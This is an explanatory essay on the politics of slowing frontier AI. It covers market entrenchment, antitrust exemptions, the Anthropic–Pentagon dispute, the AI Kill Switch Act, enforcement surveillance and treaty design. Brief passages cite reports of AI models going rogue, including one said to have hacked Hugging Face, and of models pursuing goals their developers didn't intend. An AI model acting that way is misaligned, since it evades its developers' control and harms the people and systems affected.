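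A threshold of 60 per cent, as in British Columbia, would at least rule out a narrow win, but the rules would have to specify whether that meant 60 per cent of the public or of those with an opinion. If 50 per cent of people were in favour, 30 per cent against and 20 per cent unsure, the proposal would have the support of 62.5 per cent of those with an opinion but only half of the public.

Support should also last. When British Columbia held a second referendum on the same voting system in 2009, only 39 per cent voted for it. Voters there could change their minds without much harm. If governments lifted a prohibition on superintelligence after one favourable result, they might not be able to restore it when public opinion changed, because someone could have built superintelligence by then.

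## Would a slowdown entrench the leading companies?

A slowdown could mainly protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from competition, even if voters approved it. The risk depends on the kind of rule. A ceiling on capability stops the leaders first and lets others catch up. Licences, fixed compliance costs and restrictions on open-weight models tend to entrench the leaders, because smaller companies find them harder to bear. A private agreement among the leaders deserves the most suspicion, since nobody else would have a say in it.

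### Why critics suspect the leaders

Most of the companies asking for a slowdown are ahead, and they would stay ahead if everyone slowed down equally. They employ many of the people who understand the most capable models, so they would have a large part in writing the rules. They could also afford to follow rules that would ruin a startup. And they could use a legal right to discuss a slowdown as cover for discussing prices and customers.

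The general danger is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. US airline regulation is a classic case. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it admitted no new major carriers. When Amodei compares AI with aircraft, he has safety regulation in mind, which the Federal Aviation Administration handles without deciding how many airlines the country needs. But an AI agency that licensed training runs could start out regulating only safety and end up blocking new competitors the way the Board did.

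Companies could also profit from slowing down together. Suppose four companies each plan to spend $10 billion on their next model, mainly to stop customers leaving for the other three. If all four skip it, each keeps its customers and saves $10 billion. They would want this deal even if none of them thought AI was dangerous, so their support for it would be poor evidence of danger.

Real AI companies would give up more than this example suggests, because new models also bring in new customers. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), Anthropic reached its year-end target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early. A company growing that fast has a lot to lose by holding back its next product.

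The law professor Zephyr Teachout makes the broadest version of the charge in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). AI companies have asked for immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law that overrides state ones. Teachout thinks these requests are all meant to free the companies from ordinary law, and adds that "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones". She compares the requests with the immunity that American law has given internet platforms for three decades.

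Teachout argues that collusion would weaken liability, because companies that formed a cartel could escape its pressure. One way this could happen is through the standard of care. Courts often judge a company's precautions partly by what its competitors do, and if all the companies have agreed on the same tests, a victim can't point to a more careful rival. Courts can still find a whole industry careless, but such cases are harder to win. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for having no working radio, although few tugs carried one.

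The Trump administration is suspicious too. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Senators had also tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies could sincerely want more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

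Ferguson's argument is weaker than it sounds. A company that feared a catastrophe within a year or two, and expected Congress to take longer than that to act, would make both requests. They would also suit a company that wanted a cartel, so we can't infer much about a company's motives from them.

Huamani quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as welcoming "deliberate pacing" but insisting that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Nadella wants other companies, countries and academics to take part. Microsoft has an interest in the outcome because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, but it would have little reason to include academics if it wanted only to protect that stake.

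### A ceiling and a speed limit have opposite effects

Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B and both normally advance at the same speed. The table compares a one-year ceiling at A's present level with a rule that halves everyone's speed.

| Rule | When B reaches A's present level | A's lead at that point |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | After 6 months | 6 months |
| Ceiling for a year | After 6 months | None |
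| Half speed for everyone | After 12 months | 12 months |

Under the ceiling, customers can choose between two equally good models for the second half of the year, which should push prices down. At half speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but A has the better product for twice as long. This is a problem for Amodei's kind of pacing, because a rule that only slows progress favors the leader more than one that stops progress at a fixed point.

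A cap on growth can entrench the leader even more. Suppose each company may do one large training run a year, no more than twice the size of its last. If company A's last run used 10²⁷ FLOP and company B's used 10²⁶, B needs four years to pass A's last run. By then A is at 1.6 × 10²⁸, still ten times ahead. Without the cap, B could have matched A's run in one step with enough investment. Limiting every company's runs to the same absolute size would avoid this.

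Pachocki's proposal for common limits is closer to a ceiling, so it would stop the leader first. But a leader with hundreds of safety researchers might reach the safety milestone required to pass a limit well before a follower with ten. Publishing the safety methods would remove much of that advantage, because followers could use them too.

Even a true ceiling may close the gap only for a while. If A owns four times as many chips as B when the ceiling ends, it can train a model with four times the compute and take the lead again. If a ceiling brings five companies level and then ends on a fixed date, the race that follows could also be more dangerous than the one before. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows how far ahead it is can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

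### Compliance costs and licences

Fixed costs put followers at a disadvantage because a small company pays as much as a large one. The next table compares two yearly bills. The $20 million for audits and tests is illustrative. The $200 million is roughly what Anthropic expects to invest each year in embedded evaluation and related work, and the table shows the effect if a law required every developer to spend that much.

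| Developer | Yearly AI spending | Share taken by $20 million | Share taken by $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just large enough for the FRONTIER Act | $333 million | 6% | 60% |
| Just large enough for its stricter rules | $3.3 billion | 0.6% | 6% |
| A leader | $30 billion | 0.07% | 0.7% |

Every company the act covers can afford a modest compliance cost. But a leading company's voluntary practice could become the legal minimum, and spending that Anthropic takes on by choice would put a smaller developer out of business. Regulators could avoid this by charging each company in proportion to the compute it uses and paying the evaluators from those fees.

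Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence that such costs concentrate markets. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites when enforcement began in 2018. Within a week, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of the effect faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. AI developers are much larger than most of those suppliers, so this is only a rough guide to what an AI law would do.

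Licences cause delays as well as adding costs. If an agency takes three months to review a training run, a startup that spends $30 million a month on staff and chips uses up $90 million while it waits. A leading company can keep selling its existing models during the review. A shortage of reviewers makes this worse. If the three leading companies each apply for two of the eight runs a year in the earlier licensing example, everyone else shares the remaining two. The agency could reserve places for newcomers, but the leaders would then complain, with some justification, that it was delaying safe work.

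The usual reply is that high thresholds exempt small firms. This holds for most of today's laws. A startup that spends a few million dollars on training is far below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $140 million to reach at $2 per chip-hour.

But a threshold that protects small firms today may not stay high, because regulators would have to lower it as training methods improve. At 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the two-year figure from the earlier example, a run would cost only about $15 million, and many more companies could afford it. To keep the public safe, regulators would then have to cover companies that they would prefer to exempt for the sake of competition. Duties that increase gradually with a model's measured danger would help, but exempting a small developer would not make a very dangerous model safe.

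### Would open-weight models lose out?

Microsoft led a July 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes its main argument, that relying on a few closed models leaves "a small number of single points of failure" and weakens competition. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while publishing a model's parameters lets many researchers look for weaknesses and build safeguards.

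Open-weight models also limit what closed providers can charge. Suppose a closed provider charges $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), and an open model of almost the same quality costs $2 per million to run on rented chips. A startup that processes 100 billion tokens a year pays $1 million for the closed model or $200,000 for the open one. If the law bans the open model, the startup loses that $800,000 saving, and the closed provider has less reason to lower its price.

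A law can have this effect without mentioning open weights. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, requires a complete shutdown, which only a closed provider can carry out.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and replied three days later that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", while warning that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. It also asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. The open letter defends distillation as a widely used technique. Companies that are behind rely on distillation more than the leaders do, so a crackdown would probably preserve Anthropic's lead even if Anthropic only wanted to slow authoritarian states.

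The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. All three gain when more companies run their own models.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objects more to Anthropic assuming authority over AI than to its market power. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) discusses how Anthropic changed a model's behavior without telling users, then reversed course after many researchers objected. Konwinski thinks this showed how a company that controls access to frontier AI can come to see itself as the technology's governor. He accepts that many of the people running these companies are thoughtful, but argues that their good intentions are not a system of governance.

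None of this counts against a ceiling on capability, which would probably help open-weight developers. The best open models trail the best closed ones, so the leading companies would reach the ceiling first and have to stop while open developers caught up. Customers could then get similar capabilities from a model that anyone may run. If leading companies supported a ceiling and accepted that others could publish models below it, that would be good evidence that they weren't just protecting their sales.

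Setting the ceiling too high is a greater risk for open-weight models, however, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. A lower ceiling for these models is therefore reasonable on safety grounds, even though it gives closed providers an advantage.

### Is the market already an oligopoly?

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's decisions noticeably affect the others. A slowdown could make an oligopoly in AI permanent if one already exists, or create one if newcomers still have a good chance of competing.

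Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) call Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the dominant builders of the models on which other companies base their products. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that the industry will become less competitive, because the "bigger is better" approach favours companies that already have the money and the chips. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, says cloud companies profit whichever developer wins, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic need so much computing power that they made partnerships with Microsoft and Amazon.

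Others think the market is already competitive. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that competition was thriving (Chilson, 2025). Barnett (2026) calls the opposing view "anti-monopoly groupthink" and action against generative AI companies "precrime antitrust", meaning punishment for an offence nobody has committed yet. Several business leaders told Axios in spring 2026 that their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could switch, which suggests they believe they have a choice.

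Both sides can cite market shares. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage and adding the results. These three companies alone bring the total to 2,770 (1,600 + 729 + 441). Under the American agencies' 2023 guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

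But Menlo also put OpenAI's share at 50 per cent in 2023 and Anthropic's at 12. OpenAI lost almost half its share in two years, so customers can switch. Most plausibly, a few companies dominate, but their ranking can still change quickly. A ceiling might let more companies into that group, while a speed limit with heavy licensing could fix both its membership and its ranking.

An unrestrained race is likely to concentrate the market as well, because competing at the frontier is increasingly expensive. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training a frontier model had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost $2.4 billion next year and $5.8 billion the year after, so a company that can raise at most $5 billion for a run would drop out within two years. Recursive self-improvement could put followers at an even greater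 disadvantage, since the company whose AI systems were best at AI research would improve its models fastest. Critics therefore need to compare a slowdown with the market a race would produce, which may have only one or two companies left at the frontier.

### A rule can be both self-serving and right

The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists wanted less drinking and the bootleggers wanted less legal competition. The bootleggers' profits made the laws easier to pass, but weren't evidence for or against the Baptists' view of drinking.

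According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Pachocki wrote in September that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI might benefit if everyone acted on that belief, but that doesn't affect whether it is true. Zuckerberg and Huang, who oppose a joint slowdown, also have money at stake. Dismissing arguments because the people making them stand to profit would discredit nearly everyone who knows enough to take part in the debate.

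A company's self-interest matters more when judging the details of the rules it proposes than when judging its views on whether AI is dangerous. Those views deserve a hearing, but people who don't stand to gain should check its preferred threshold, definition of distillation or method of testing. A company that asks only for rules that burden the companies behind it is less believable than one that asks for a limit on itself.

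### How to talk about safety without a cartel

Antitrust specialists mostly oppose giving the companies an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of unnamed experts. Virtually none wanted Congress to create a special exemption, and the most common view was that the antitrust agencies should issue guidance instead. One expert mentioned "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another worried that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, other political goals would soon be used as excuses too. Guidance is also easier to change or withdraw than a statute if it goes wrong.

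The opposite worry is that uncertainty about antitrust law deters useful cooperation. Lawfare has argued that a cautious company may avoid working with competitors merely because it thinks the authorities might act, and favours safe harbours for safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says fear of antitrust law may prevent cooperation such as joint testing, information sharing and pooling resources. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

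These positions conflict less than they seem to, since talking about safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing to stop. Hanley and Rao want safety talks to have a proper structure "until real leadership arrives in Washington", with no exemption. Trade associations already use fairly standard precautions that could provide one:

- A written agenda limits the talks to matters such as test methods, security flaws and incidents.
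- Prices, customers, release dates and plans for computing power are off limits.
- An antitrust lawyer attends and can end the meeting.
- The companies publish minutes, with security details removed.

Adding smaller developers and academics to the meetings would partly address Nadella's objection. They would probably also complain if the leading companies started writing standards that no one else could meet.

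Sharing figures is harder. Until 2023 the American antitrust agencies had guidelines for surveys of prices and wages among health-care providers. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none accounting for more than a quarter of the total. AI companies would struggle to meet these conditions, because METR's time horizon almost doubles in three months and the United States has barely five frontier companies. An auditor could instead collect current figures privately and publish only whether each company had met a stated safety standard.

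Teachout would rely more on ordinary law, enforced by many people. If state attorneys general, injured people and whistleblowers can all go to court, a company that captures the federal regulator can still be sued. She also wants safety laws on top of liability. But her claim that investors won't fund a product with disclosed catastrophic risks looks doubtful, because Amodei has warned of catastrophe for years and investors still buy Anthropic's shares.

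Not all critics of monopoly share Teachout's preference for existing law over a specialised regulator. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) conclude that rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust enforcement afterwards. This argument is stronger for a slowdown than for most markets, because a court that broke up a cartel after five years couldn't give the excluded companies those years back. Narechania and Sitaraman also consider open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition.

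Other safeguards would limit what the leaders could do with their position. Ramzanali and Wheeler would bar model providers from discriminating unfairly in price, speed or quality against companies that depend on them. This rule would matter more during a ceiling, since a provider that can't win customers with a better model may be tempted to slow a competitor's access instead. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* goes further and suggests keeping model developers out of related markets, stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers, and examining mergers and partnerships more strictly.

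The most radical safeguard is public ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into government agencies. Innovation would be run like the American national laboratories, separately from computing operations. The companies' shareholders would no longer profit from a slowdown, but Google would remain private, and the government would set the pace for a competitor of its own agencies.

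## Would limits give governments too much power?

Any limit strong enough to restrain OpenAI or Google would give some government power over them. A president could use that power to punish companies he dislikes. Enforcing the limit could lead to lasting surveillance of computing and research. An agreement between the United States and China could bind countries that had no part in writing it. The danger of punishment is the best documented, because an American judge has found that the government retaliated against an AI company for criticising it. The other two dangers depend much more on the kind of limit.

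The table compares one power that the government has already used with three proposals.

| Power | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban of June 2026 | Commerce Department | No published standard | Until the department lifts it | Mainly the department, since Congress exempted most export decisions from ordinary court review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | The secretary's own finding that an incident occurred | No limit | The secretary or a federal appeals court |
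| Searches for banned research | Possibly an international judge | Not settled | As long as the ban lasts | Not settled |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China | Reports from a technical body and members' own intelligence | No end date | Only the two together |

### Could a president punish a company?

The best evidence comes from a dispute over military contracts. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to compel it to provide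 Claude on the grounds that the model was essential to national security.

After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials justified all three actions in a four-page memo that they wrote after taking two of them. They had also kept negotiating a contract with the company they alleged was a saboteur, and they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model.

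A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government by two votes to one. Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, explains that for the majority the second law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". An open restriction in a contract can therefore count as a risk, just as secret sabotage can. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic asked the full court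 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the government by arguing that the military needs certainty from a supplier it depends on. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in civilian work, as Hegseth tried to do.

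Kevin Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues against this kind of discretion in general. He says people should know the rules in advance, and officials should act only with clear authority and treat like cases alike. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) argues that the June export ban failed on all three counts. Other companies also had models that were good at hacking, but only Anthropic got a letter.

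Another Cato writer, Juan Londoño, dislikes formal approval like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, but thinks the current informal system may be worse. He points out in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that a system created by Congress would at least require public reasons for decisions and a chance to appeal. The unpublished framework for reviewing models instead relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That gives companies good reason to keep quiet about their disagreements with the president.

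### Would the proposed laws be any safer?

The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on the export letter, because the secretary could act only after an incident and would have to report to Congress. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, wants the government to have "clear authority and process" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*).

But three of the four kinds of incident in the U.S. House of Representatives bill require no actual harm. For example, a model pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend would count. Frontier models do unintended things often enough that a hostile secretary could probably find an incident at a disfavoured company and overlook similar ones elsewhere. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the bill exempts what companies submit from freedom-of-information laws.

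A company could appeal, but only to the court that deferred to the government in Anthropic's case. That court took 200 days to decide the case, even though it had agreed to expedite it. At METR's latest rate, the length of task AI can complete grows by a factor of about three and a half in 200 days, so a model could be obsolete by the time the company won its appeal. The court had also refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

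Critics already fear that the shutdown power could become a political weapon, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. The sponsors cite polling that shows 86 per cent support for a mandatory off switch, but people who want a switch may not want this administration or the next one to control it.

Licensing would give officials even more leverage, because they could hurt a company just by delaying its licence. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) warns that this would politicise AI development. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that even a well-intentioned choke point passes to whoever wins the next election. Supporters of strict limits should take this concern seriously whichever party is in power.

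### Don't governments have these powers already?

The US government already has much of this power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can send a company a letter imposing an export licence requirement immediately, without consulting the public. The June letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to fix the problem. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the government for having blunt emergency tools but no proportionate remedies. Rejecting a new law would leave those tools in place.

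This is a good argument only for a law that replaces the old powers instead of adding to them. Officials who can choose among several powers will tend to use the one with the fewest checks. In Anthropic's case, for example, the government lost under one law and won under another. Congress could specify that its new procedure is the only way to restrict a model on safety grounds, but the Kill Switch Act contains no such clause.

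Supporters of limits also reply that unrestrained development could concentrate power far more than limits would. If recursive self-improvement put one company far ahead, its executives, or a government that took it over, might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) therefore recommends a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries advance together over perhaps a decade instead of a year. An opinion article in Asia Times also calls concentrated control the greater danger but argues for more competition instead of slower progress. Competition is a good check on companies that are roughly level, but it may not help if one of them can improve its models faster than the rest can copy them.

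Limits would prevent a concentration of power only if governments obeyed them too. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that sell AI, so a secret government laboratory would be exempt. A state that restricted its companies while building superintelligence itself would be more dangerous than either the companies or the restrictions. MIRI's draft treaty is better on this point because it would also bind governments.

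### How much surveillance would enforcement need?

Some of the best evidence for this worry comes from a researcher who wants restrictions to be enforceable. Scher warns that some methods of checking research could enable political repression and the suppression of legitimate work. The more intrusive ones include:

- automated filters that read what people ask AI models and what the models answer
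- official review of research before publication
- secure offices where researchers can't bring their own phones
- lie detectors and sting operations

The filters would affect the most people, since software would scan every conversation with a capable model. Companies already scan for some prohibited uses, but under a treaty they would have to prove to outside inspectors that the scanning was complete. AI would also make it much easier to search the records of those conversations for something else, such as criticism of the government.

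Powers like these tend to grow. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed a law that let investigators demand business records in terrorism cases. The National Security Agency later used that law to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and a special court approved this in secret. The public found out in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection.

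Controls on publication have a similar history. In the 1990s the American government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. A court sided with him in 1999 but withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. By then Bernstein had waited most of a decade.

AI would be even harder to control fairly because safety research and capabilities research overlap. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety work and helped make ChatGPT useful. An official with the power to ban research on better training methods could also stop some safety research, perhaps without realising it.

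How much surveillance a limit requires depends heavily on what it restricts. A ceiling on the largest training runs mostly requires inspectors to count chips in big data centres, which reveals little about anyone's private life. MIRI's draft would leave hobbyists alone at first, because it exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. But if better methods keep tripling what each FLOP achieves every year, within five years one good gaming card could do what those 16 chips can do today.

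Governments that impose a long halt have to restrict researchers, monitor smaller and smaller computers, or accept that the halt will get weaker. With a two-year slowdown near the frontier, they could mostly avoid that choice. This seems a strong reason to prefer short limits on large training runs, unless one agrees with Lifland that safety work needs many years.

### Would two powers rule everyone else?

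Under MIRI's draft, other countries would have no vote and no agreed conditions for ending the halt. When Anthropic called in June for a way to pause, a commentary from the National University of Singapore raised a similar objection: "a pause toward what, exactly?"

The obvious precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted together. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and forbids all other members from acquiring one. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate disarmament in good faith.

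The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined and gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The cost of building weapons also helped limit their spread, as did alliances, because countries under American protection had less need for their own.

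The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty caused lasting resentment. India refused to join, and in 1998 its future foreign minister Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". He argued that if the five recognized nuclear powers thought nuclear weapons were necessary for their own security, they couldn't reasonably tell India that it didn't need them. Ten years later the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India anyway, so countries that had kept the treaty's rules saw India get much of the same benefit without joining.

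The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term. In 1995 its members made it permanent, and the countries without nuclear weapons lost their best leverage over those that had them. The five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers still have their weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

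An AI treaty would differ from the nuclear treaty in several ways, some of which are in its favour. MIRI's draft would stop the United States and China, like other countries, from training larger models, whereas the nuclear treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep testing and building weapons, so Singh's complaint about a double standard would be weaker. But the two countries would still start with the best models and most of the chips, and their companies could keep selling access to both.

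Other differences make an AI treaty harder to accept than the nuclear one. Most countries never wanted nuclear weapons, but nearly all want the better medicine and faster growth that more capable AI might bring. They would also have less say than they do over nuclear inspections, where most seats on the IAEA's board belong to countries without nuclear weapons. And the draft permits bombing data centres in countries that never signed it, while the nuclear treaty gives no one the right to attack.

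Countries without frontier companies, however, already live under rules they didn't make. The June export ban cut off users everywhere, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, describes Europeans as angry. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that the US secretary of state told diplomats to play down foreign fears of an American "kill switch". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use the most powerful models are quietly moving out of open politics. A treaty that gave other countries even a modest vote might increase their influence.

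### Could resilience make limits unnecessary?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should prepare for harm instead of restricting development. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience the main response to catastrophic risks. Resilience means that people can withstand and recover from an attack or accident, for example because hospitals have backups and laboratories check who is ordering dangerous DNA. It needs no central authority that could abuse its power, and it helps against human attackers as well as AI.

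In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what makes a measure "extraordinary". It responds to predicted harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these features a measure has, the better its justification must be. The measures discussed here differ a lot by this standard:

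| Measure | Responds to predicted harm? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses normal government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after an incident | Mostly no | Yes, customers | No, if Congress passes the law |
| June export ban | Yes | Yes, users worldwide | Yes |
| Licences for large training runs | Yes | Yes, careful developers too | No, if Congress passes the law |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Yes, researchers and other countries | No, if legislatures approve it |

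Resilience depends on many more people than a limit does, an objection Downes (2026) quotes from the essay itself. Suppose 10,000 hospitals and power companies need to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted hacking. If 95 per cent do so in time, 500 remain exposed, and automated attackers can try them all. A limit on the most capable models requires only a handful of companies to comply.

The deeper disagreement is about what AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread gradually, like electricity, which would give people time to adapt. The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that drastic restrictions would do great damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but relying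 on resilience alone would be worse if it doesn't.

Resilience is useful with or without limits, so governments should invest in it. A slowdown would also give hospitals and power companies more time to prepare for the next models. There is therefore a strong case for using resilience to supplement limits, but the case for using it to replace them is strong only for people who think an unrecoverable disaster is very unlikely.

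### Which safeguards would work?

Each safeguard helps with some abuses much more than others.

| Safeguard | Against punishing companies | Against lasting surveillance | Against rule by two powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court review | Good but slow | Good if hearings aren't secret | Weak, since no court stands above the two |
| Expiry dates | Good | Good | Good if others vote on renewal |
| Split authority | Good if the second body is independent | Fair | Weak if only the two share power |
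| Published reasons | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Seats for other countries | None | Weak | Good |

How well **expiry dates** limit a power depends on who can renew it. According to Lawfare, laws without expiry dates tend to stay on the books. But every president since Carter has renewed the emergency he declared over Iran in 1979, because a president can do so alone. The law behind the phone-records programme needed a vote in Congress to continue, and it lapsed in 2020 without one. A limit on AI should therefore end unless someone other than the official enforcing it agrees to renew it.

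Court review would work better if it were automatic and early. When an American federal court issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, the order normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the court extends it. The Kill Switch Act could use the same rule. The secretary could shut a model down at once, but after 14 days the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger remained. This would reverse the present arrangement, in which the company has to sue while its model stays off. Judges would still tend to defer to the government on national security, so the law should require them to examine the evidence themselves.

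Splitting authority takes more than requiring one official to consult others. The homeland security secretary would have to consult two other officials, but the president can dismiss all three. An independent commission would be somewhat better, though in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several such bodies while they challenged their dismissals in court. A judge is a more reliable second decision-maker because the president can't dismiss judges.

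Other safeguards work better when the government publishes its reasons. Because the government had to hand over its records, Lin could see that its case against Anthropic was thin. In the export dispute, by contrast, the White House's former AI adviser David Sacks called the flaw in Fable 5 grave, while Anthropic said that other companies' public models had the same weaknesses. Rozenshtein notes that Amazon, whose report seems to have prompted the ban, invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. An independent test, published without the details that would help attackers, could have shown who was right.

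**Seats for other countries** are the hardest to get, because the United States and China won't let anyone outvote them on their own security. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a possible model for a compromise. If its members can't reach consensus, they can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. An AI treaty could let the United States and China keep their vetoes over new limits, but end the halt unless a majority of the other members voted every few years to renew it. That would make the treaty fairer, but also riskier in the view of anyone who thinks superintelligence is still too dangerous to build.
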